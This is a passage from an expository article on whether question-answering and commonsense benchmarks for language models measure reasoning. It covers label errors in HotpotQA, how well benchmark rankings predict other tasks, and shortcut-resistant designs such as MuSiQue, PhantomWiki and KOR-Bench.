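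Of the 250 questions, 66 (26%) were rejected and another six were found to have wrong gold answers. On the 184 questions that weren't rejected, 24 models were tested. Four of them, including two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made no mistakes, 19 made between one and four, and Mistral Small made ten.

On average, 91% of models' errors on the original questions disappeared after the cleaning. Differences in answer wording, such as "Salma Hayek" versus the longer form of her name, can't explain this, because Vendrow and colleagues had GPT-4o accept equivalent answers when they scored the original version. Their figures imply that a typical model got roughly 25 of the original 250 questions wrong under this lenient grading, for an accuracy of about 90%. Yun and colleagues' best models got 66% by exact match. The two studies used different models and prompts, but a good part of the apparent room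 for improvement on HotpotQA seems to come from correct answers being marked wrong because of their wording.

The cleaning probably made the benchmark easier as well. The researchers read only the questions on which some model had failed, and a hard question is more likely than an easy one to fall into that group and then be rejected as ambiguous. They also point out that they would miss a bad question if every model agreed with its gold answer. By early 2025, the sound part of HotpotQA was probably too easy to rank strong models, and much of the remaining spread in scores probably came from questions that shouldn't count. Some labels for supporting facts are also wrong, though apparently few. *XHotpotQA* (2026), which translates the benchmark, reports five questions whose labels point to sentences that don't exist.

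Some old benchmarks are less noisy. Vendrow and colleagues rejected just five of 200 Winograd schemas, and bad items explained only a tenth of the models' errors. After cleaning, errors still ranged from 3 for the best model to 39 for the worst. In one schema, someone stirs coffee with a pen for lack of a spoon, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. We can infer little from these results about the crowdsourced questions in WinoGrande.

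### Do the rankings carry over to other tasks?

Benchmark scores might still be useful for choosing a model even if nobody can say exactly what they measure. Psychologists use the term criterion validity for the degree to which a test's scores predict performance on other tasks that need the same ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested the criterion validity of commonsense benchmarks using 23 open models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

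Gevers and Daelemans tested models on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA, and on a repaired version of each. The repaired WinoGrande is WinoWhat, a reworded set that both researchers had helped create. The repaired Social IQa leaves out the faulty items Mousavi and colleagues identified, GoldenSwag is a filtered HellaSwag, and the new PIQA has reworded questions. Gevers and Daelemans then tested the same models on eight other tasks, chosen because each depends on something the text leaves unstated. They scored each option by its average log-likelihood per token and took the highest-scoring one as the model's answer. In four of the eight tasks, the same answer labels recur across items. For these, they first subtracted the log-likelihood each label got with "N/A" in place of the question, so that a label wouldn't be chosen just because it was common.

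Spearman's correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the models. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The benchmarks' rankings correlated well with each other but inconsistently with those from the other tasks. The clearest positive correlations were with False Beliefs, where models must infer what a character with outdated information thinks, and TRIP, where they must judge whether a series of physical events is possible. Several correlations were negative for Implicature, which tests whether models understand what a speaker suggests without saying it.

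The average correlation between WinoGrande and the eight tasks was 0.34. A model's rank on one of these tasks differed from its WinoGrande rank by 5.7 places on average, which is only about a quarter less than the 7.7 places expected for 23 models if the two rankings were unrelated. Typically, one of the top three models on WinoGrande was also in the top three on the other task.

Repairing the benchmarks didn't make them better at predicting performance on other tasks. Three of the repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals did, so they predicted about equally well. WinoWhat, the paraphrased version of WinoGrande, ranked the models differently, and its correlation with False Beliefs was only 0.351, compared with 0.883 for WinoGrande. Removing a shortcut should make a test a better measure of the underlying ability, so this result casts doubt on the idea that rewording reveals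 the models' true reasoning. It may also reflect problems with WinoWhat itself. At least one of its sample paraphrases reversed the right answer, and errors like that would make the ranking less reliable.

### What survives the controls

Large, recent models tend to do well across benchmarks, so a correlation of 0.883 between WinoGrande and False Beliefs doesn't show that both measure common sense. Gevers and Daelemans therefore added three control tests, on grammar, graduate-level science, and university maths and formal logic. Scores on the maths and logic test also predicted scores on False Beliefs. After they controlled for model size, model family and the control tests, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and any of the eight tasks remained statistically significant.

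This result is weaker than it sounds. With only 23 models, and after removing the effects of six families, size and the controls, a remaining correlation would have to be around 0.5 to pass even an ordinary significance test. Gevers and Daelemans ran many such tests and applied a stricter threshold. Some of the remaining correlations were large, particularly between HellaSwag and TRIP. They acknowledge that their study had too little statistical power to rule out a real connection.

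The controls may also remove some of what the benchmarks ought to detect. Formal logic requires reasoning, so a commonsense test that measured reasoning perfectly should overlap with it. If Qwen models reason better than OPT models, adjusting for model family removes that difference too. The study therefore found no clear evidence that commonsense scores add information beyond the controls, but this doesn't show that the scores are unrelated to reasoning.

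A more practical test gave the benchmarks some support. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a statistical model to five of the families, used it to predict the results of the sixth, and repeated this for each family. They compared predictions based only on size and the control tests with predictions that also used commonsense scores. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

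| Task | Items | Did commonsense scores help predict an unseen family? |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | 192 | Yes: R² for accuracy rose from −0.28 to 0.48 |
| TRIP | about 100 | Yes: R² for accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.45 |
| Presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted) | 201 | Somewhat: R² for accuracy reached 0.24 |
| Implicature | 121 | On one of two measures |
| Indirect Requests | 64 | On one of two measures |
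| TimeDial (times in conversations) | 60 | Yes, but on the only usable measure |
| SARC7 (sarcasm) | about 100 | No: predictions were worse than the average |
| CEI (speakers' feelings) | 31 | No: predictions were worse than the average |

Commonsense scores clearly helped predict how an unfamiliar family of models would do on two of the eight tasks. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that these two tasks resemble the benchmarks most closely, because they also involve picking the option that fits a described situation. If so, part of the predictive value may come from the shared format.

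The pattern also doesn't match what the benchmarks are supposed to measure. If Social IQa tested social reasoning and PIQA physical reasoning, each should have predicted tasks in its own area best. But overall, benchmarks correlated less with tasks in their own area than with tasks outside it. Some of the poor results are due to small tests. With only 31 items, a CEI score has a standard error of up to nine points, and no benchmark could predict scores that noisy well. WinoGrande's failure to predict sarcasm is also weak evidence against it, since it wasn't designed to test sarcasm.

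The choice of models also limits the conclusions. All 23 date from 2022 to 2024. Nine are OPT or Pythia base models, and the rest were trained to follow instructions. Some of the high correlations could come mainly from the gap between these two groups. WinoGrande would probably predict less among current models, whose scores are closer together and nearer the ceiling. The study didn't include CommonsenseQA or HotpotQA, so their criterion validity is untested here.

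## Which test designs separate reasoning from the rest?

A single score can't show how much of a model's performance comes from reasoning, memory or luck, but comparing several scores on the same questions can help. Researchers change the model's input, keep everything else the same, and check which answers change. HotpotQA suits this approach because Yang and colleagues marked the paragraphs containing the evidence needed to answer each question.

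### The same questions under six conditions

The protocol below combines controls that research teams have mostly used separately. The scores are invented for a hypothetical test with 1,000 bridge questions and a grader who accepts any correct wording.

| What the model receives | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten paragraphs, no question | 4% | 4% |
| Question, no documents | 50% | 20% |
| Question and either gold paragraph alone | 68% | 44% |
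| Question and both gold paragraphs | 88% | 84% |
| Question and all ten paragraphs | 84% | 74% |
| Question and a search tool | 78% | 62% |

In the third condition, the model answers twice, once with each gold paragraph, and gets the point if either answer is right. The protocol therefore takes seven answers per question. The closed-book prompt has to ask the model to guess from memory.

A researcher who ran only the last condition would report that A beats B by 16 points. Comparing the conditions shows where that lead comes from:

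| Comparison | What it estimates | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | Answers available from memory or by guessing | 50 | 20 |
| Either gold paragraph, minus no documents | What a single paragraph adds | 18 | 24 |
| Both gold paragraphs, minus either alone | Answers that depended on having both | 20 | 40 |
| Both gold paragraphs, minus all ten | Cost of the distractor paragraphs | 4 | 10 |
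| All ten paragraphs, minus search | Cost of having to search | 6 | 12 |
| 100, minus both gold paragraphs | Errors despite having the facts: bad inferences, misreadings, disputed gold answers | 12 | 16 |

With only the gold paragraphs, A's lead falls from 16 points to four. Distractor paragraphs and search account for the 12-point difference, and the remaining lead may come from memory rather than reasoning.

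B gained twice as many points as A from having both paragraphs, but it also had more room to improve. With only one gold paragraph, A failed 32% of the questions and B failed 56%. With both, A answered 63% of the questions it had failed (20 of 32) and B answered 71% (40 of 56). Even these percentages aren't directly comparable, because the questions A failed are probably more obscure.

A fairer comparison uses only the questions that both models failed whenever a gold paragraph was missing. Suppose there are 250 of these, and given both paragraphs, A answers 155 correctly (62%) and B answers 170 (68%). The six-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The researcher can conclude that A is the better choice for answering questions with this search tool, but has no evidence that A is better at combining facts.

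CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande have no gold paragraphs, so only part of the protocol applies to them. A researcher can show the options without the question, score twin sentences together, and state the missing fact in the prompt. Stating the fact is the closest equivalent to a gold-only test, but a carelessly worded fact can give away the answer.

### Why the differences don't add up neatly

The effects interact, so none of these differences can be attributed to a single cause. Suppose A and B use the same search engine, and it misses a gold paragraph for a quarter of the questions. If each model then does as well as it does with one gold paragraph, A's accuracy on those questions falls from 84% to 68% and B's from 74% to 44%. Over the whole test, A loses 4 points and B loses 7.5, so B appears to be worse at searching only because it has memorized less.

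The drop in score attributed to searching also includes some reasoning errors, as in the North Star example. In the single-paragraph condition, a model may combine the supplied fact with one it learned in training. The protocol counts this as a shortcut, even though it is a sound two-hop inference. Subtracting scores doesn't show how often either happens, so the protocol is better for comparing models than for measuring any one model's reasoning quality.

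### Questions that need every hop

Test designers can also try to remove shortcuts in advance. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built the multi-hop questions in *MuSiQue* out of single-hop ones so they could check each hop separately. They wanted to rule out the one-paragraph shortcuts that work on many HotpotQA questions.

Adding hops doesn't discourage such shortcuts. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, it completes k hops with probability pᵏ. If it can answer the last hop by itself with probability r, skipping the others succeeds with probability r however many there are. With p = 0.9 and four hops, working through the question succeeds 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time is the better strategy. Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted r to be below pᵏ, and built the benchmark as follows:

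1. They collected single-hop questions and their Wikipedia paragraphs from five datasets. They dropped any that five trained models all failed completely, since these were probably faulty.
2. They looked for pairs in which the answer to one question is a name that appears in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) pairs with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba).
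3. They trained copies of Longformer, a language model from 2020, to look for shortcuts. The models tried each opening question without its paragraph, and each follow-up question with the linking name hidden. An opening question passed if the models' average F1 was below 0.5. A follow-up passed if it was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 when the models also failed to pick out the right paragraph reliably.
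4. They joined the surviving pairs into chains of two to four hops. They divided the chains so that the training questions shared no hop, answer or gold paragraph with the test questions.
5. They added distractor paragraphs to bring each question's total to 20. These came from the gold paragraphs of other single-hop questions, so that the real gold paragraphs would not stand out.
6. They paid 17 crowdworkers about $11,000 in total to turn each chain into one question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"
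7. They gave each question an unanswerable version, in which the answer to one randomly chosen hop appears in none of the paragraphs.

The third step passed 74.5% of the opening questions but only 26.5% of the follow-ups. The finished benchmark has 24,814 answerable questions. Researchers still use it; *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for instance, tests models on all 2,417 questions in the benchmark's development set, about half of which have two hops.

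To see how far shortcuts could get on MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues trained deliberately limited models on about 20,000 questions from each of three benchmarks:

| F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Paragraphs without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question without paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
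| People (most common of three answers) | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

A model that must rely on shortcuts because it cannot combine paragraphs scores about half as high on MuSiQue as on HotpotQA. But a model of the same design that can combine paragraphs scored only 47.3 on MuSiQue, and disconnected reasoning could reach four fifths of that score. A right answer from the second model was therefore still weak evidence that it had connected the facts.

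The filter in the third step and the careful division in the fourth both helped. Without the filter, the one-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2, although those questions were worded by a language model rather than by people, which may have made them easier. With a random division into training and test questions, the score rose to 85.1.

Scoring each question together with its unanswerable version, as in the team's earlier sufficiency test, cut the one-paragraph model's score from 35.7 to 2.3 and the best full model's from 52.3 to 34.8. One of the researchers checked 50 versions by hand and disagreed with the answerable or unanswerable label on five, so some labels may be wrong.

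### What MuSiQue's construction costs

A filter that relies on trained models removes only the shortcuts those models can use. Trivedi and colleagues estimated how many shortcuts remained by repeating the filter on the validation questions, with models trained on the finished benchmark. This time 79.0% of the follow-ups passed, so about a fifth still had a shortcut that the new models could use.

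MuSiQue might be hard only for models similar to Longformer, the type used to filter it. But an older kind of neural network that had played no part in the filtering scored 13.6, well below the Longformer-based models, so the difficulty isn't specific to that type of model. We can't infer much from this about which shortcuts a much stronger model might find.

Joining questions mechanically also produces sentences that nobody would normally write. One MuSiQue question asks how many Germans live in the colonial holding on Aruba's continent that Prazeres's country governed. The intermediate answers are South America, Portugal and Brazil, and the gold answer is 5 million. A model might fail because it can't parse the wording, even if it could easily combine the facts.

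Templates make the wording more regular, but that can create new shortcuts. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA from handwritten templates and facts in Wikidata. Some rely on one of 28 logical rules, such as

father(a, b) ∧ father(b, c) ⇒ grandfather(a, c).

Ho and colleagues put every question that a single-hop model could solve into the training set and drew the development and test questions from the rest. Yet when Trivedi and colleagues tested the dataset, a model that never saw the question got an F1 of 50.1 for its answers and 92.0 for identifying the gold paragraphs. Those paragraphs probably stand out because they mention each other. Even the example that Ho and colleagues print, which asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, the 7th Earl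 of Exeter, has a possible shortcut, since a reader could guess the 5th Earl by counting back two.

### Removing questions that models can already answer

A control that takes less work is to run a closed-book test first and discard the questions that models get right. *RECON* gave GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash its 1,604 questions about fictional criminal, medical and financial cases without the case files. It discarded the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the three models answered correctly, leaving 1,414.

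Because the cases are fictional, the filter mostly catches questions with a guessable answer, and some of those guesses are luck. On a question with six options, at least two of three models guessing at random will be right 7% of the time. The filter may also miss guessable questions, because the prompt told the models to abstain unless they were confident. It is also slightly unfair to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were part of the filter and also took the main test, because it removed many of the questions they could guess, while other models kept more of their lucky guesses.

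The same filter would badly distort HotpotQA. GPT-5 mini answered 67 of 100 sampled HotpotQA questions without documents, so removing those would leave 33. If six of the 100 had a faulty gold answer that no model would give, those six would grow from 6% of the test to 18%.

*RECON* also shows why a control should change only one thing. To rule out retrieval errors, it replaced the written case file with the structured record behind it, which raised the best accuracy from 22.4% to 54.6%. But the structured record was also longer and stated how the facts depend on one another, so the gain doesn't come from retrieval alone. On simple questions about the order and timing of events, the best model did worse with the structured record (23.5%) than with the case file (35.3%), because the record leaves out some of the case file's detail.

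### Inventing a whole world

CRiT-QA replaced the names along a chain of real facts, which can make the new text conflict with what a model already knows. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) point out in *PhantomWiki* that changing Mozart's birth year to 2025 would also require editing Beethoven's article, since the two may have met in 1787. They avoid this problem by using only fictional people.

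PhantomWiki generates family trees and friendships, then gives each person a date of birth, a job and a hobby. It uses templates to write an article about each person, with sentences like "The job of David is a farmer." A set of grammar rules generates the questions, and a logic program works out every correct answer. Each test can use a new set of people and articles, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

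Researchers can vary the reasoning and the amount of text separately. The articles mention only immediate relatives, so finding a nephew takes two steps (find a sibling, then the sibling's son) and finding a second cousin takes five. Adding people to the world makes the text longer without making the questions more complicated. With all the articles in the prompt and written reasoning, the models' F1 scores were:

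| Model | 50 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 52.4 | 19.7 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.4 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6 | 25.2 |

The first three models score within about four points of one another in the small world, but GPT-4o leads the other two by at least 15 points in the larger one. A benchmark with only the larger world would make GPT-4o look like a much better reasoner, even though most of its lead comes from handling more text. All four models are from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores don't show how current systems perform.

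The templated articles are monotonous and cover a narrow subject. Gong and colleagues tried having Llama 3.3 70B write them instead, but it introduced factual errors, so they kept the templates. A developer could train a model on thousands of such worlds and raise its score without improving its reasoning about anything except relatives and hobbies. Gong and colleagues haven't yet tested how well the benchmark resists memorisation. Even the small world still requires substantial reading, since its articles run to about 16,000 tokens.

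### Supplying the rules

*KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a rule it is unlikely to have seen and questions that depend on that rule. It has 125 rules, with ten questions for each. The rules are divided equally among five categories: new mathematical operations, logic, ciphers, puzzles and counterfactual stories.

The questions depend on the rules, since GPT-4o scored 58.0% with them and 12.6% without them. The counterfactual stories are especially useful because each question has a different answer in real life, so a wrong answer can show whether the model relied on what it already knew. One question asks for the most reliable way to preserve food. In the world of the series *Attack on Titan*, the gold answer is a very cold mineral called Iceburst Stone, and one of the wrong options is refrigeration. On the counterfactual questions, GPT-4o gave the real-life answer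 81.6% of the time without the rules. With them, it did so only 4.8% of the time and gave the gold answer 92.0% of the time.

Ma and colleagues call the benchmark "knowledge-orthogonal" but acknowledge that background knowledge still helps. One puzzle asks for the fewest steps from "head" to "tale", changing one letter at a time and using only valid words. The gold answer is five, but anyone who knows "hele", a rare verb meaning to hide, can do it in four: head, held, hele, hale, tale. The answer depends on an unstated assumption about which words count as valid, and assumptions of this kind also make some commonsense items ambiguous.

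Written rules also remove much of what makes common sense difficult, because a model following a cipher doesn't have to work out which facts matter or what people normally assume. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 82.8% on the ciphers, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o, but the two models scored within a point of each other on the counterfactual stories. The ciphers probably measure how reliably a model carries out many small operations, which is little evidence of whether it would realise that a rental car has to be at the agency.

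### Training models to know less

While all these designs change the test, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) changed the model in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with labels such as PERSON184, then trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether their training text had real names or labels. A model trained on the labels can still learn how sentences work, but has little opportunity to learn who did what.

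In the largest pair of models, with three billion parameters, the model trained on real names scored 40.3% on LAMA, a closed-book test of factual recall, and the model trained on labels scored 3.8%. When the prompt supplied the relevant text, the model trained on labels did slightly better, scoring 49.8% compared with 46.8%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it relies more on the text it is given.

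The low closed-book score doesn't show how much the model stored, because the names in the test questions were also replaced. Nobody can say where PERSON1 was born without a document, however much they know. The replacement also missed between 10% and 13% of the names, which stayed in the training text.

The model trained on labels also did better on CommonsenseQA, 45.5% against 40.8%. Removing names leaves most everyday knowledge in the training text, so this result doesn't show that the model reasoned without such knowledge. For example, a model can still learn what umbrellas are for from text in which PERSON184 puts up an umbrella in the rain. The method suits HotpotQA better because its questions are mostly about named people, places and works, but Cohen and colleagues didn't test that benchmark.

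Cost also limits the method, because researchers have to train each model from scratch. Cohen and colleagues then fine-tuned theirs on every benchmark. The results can help show how much a benchmark rewards factual memory, but not how well a commercial model reasons.

### Can knowledge and inference be separated at all?

A sceptic could argue that none of these designs isolates reasoning, because inference always uses knowledge. PhantomWiki supplies every fact about its people but doesn't state that a nephew can be a sibling's son. A model that hasn't learned this will fail a question that depends on it, and giving it the definition would do part of the inference for it. The problem is worse for commonsense questions, such as the one about Robert and Samuel, because filling in unstated assumptions is part of the skill being tested.

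This is a good argument against treating any score as a pure measure of reasoning. Comparing two models doesn't require a pure measure, because their knowledge only has to be similar enough that it can't explain the difference in their scores. For example, researchers can ask both models what a nephew is before using questions about nephews. WinoGrande's twin sentences provide a similar control within a single model. If a model answers the question about Robert correctly with "less" time but not with "more", it probably isn't missing a fact about schools, since both sentences rely on the same one.

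Results from designs with different weaknesses can also support each other. If one model beats another on PhantomWiki, it might just be better at reading templates. That explanation becomes less likely if it also wins on MuSiQue with the gold paragraphs supplied, because people worded those questions and the paragraphs come from Wikipedia. Memory could explain the MuSiQue result but not the PhantomWiki result. Together, the two results are better evidence of a difference in reasoning than either alone, though some other cause could still explain both. Researchers would also need to check the ranking on other tasks, since the repaired commonsense benchmarks predicted performance elsewhere no better than the originals did.
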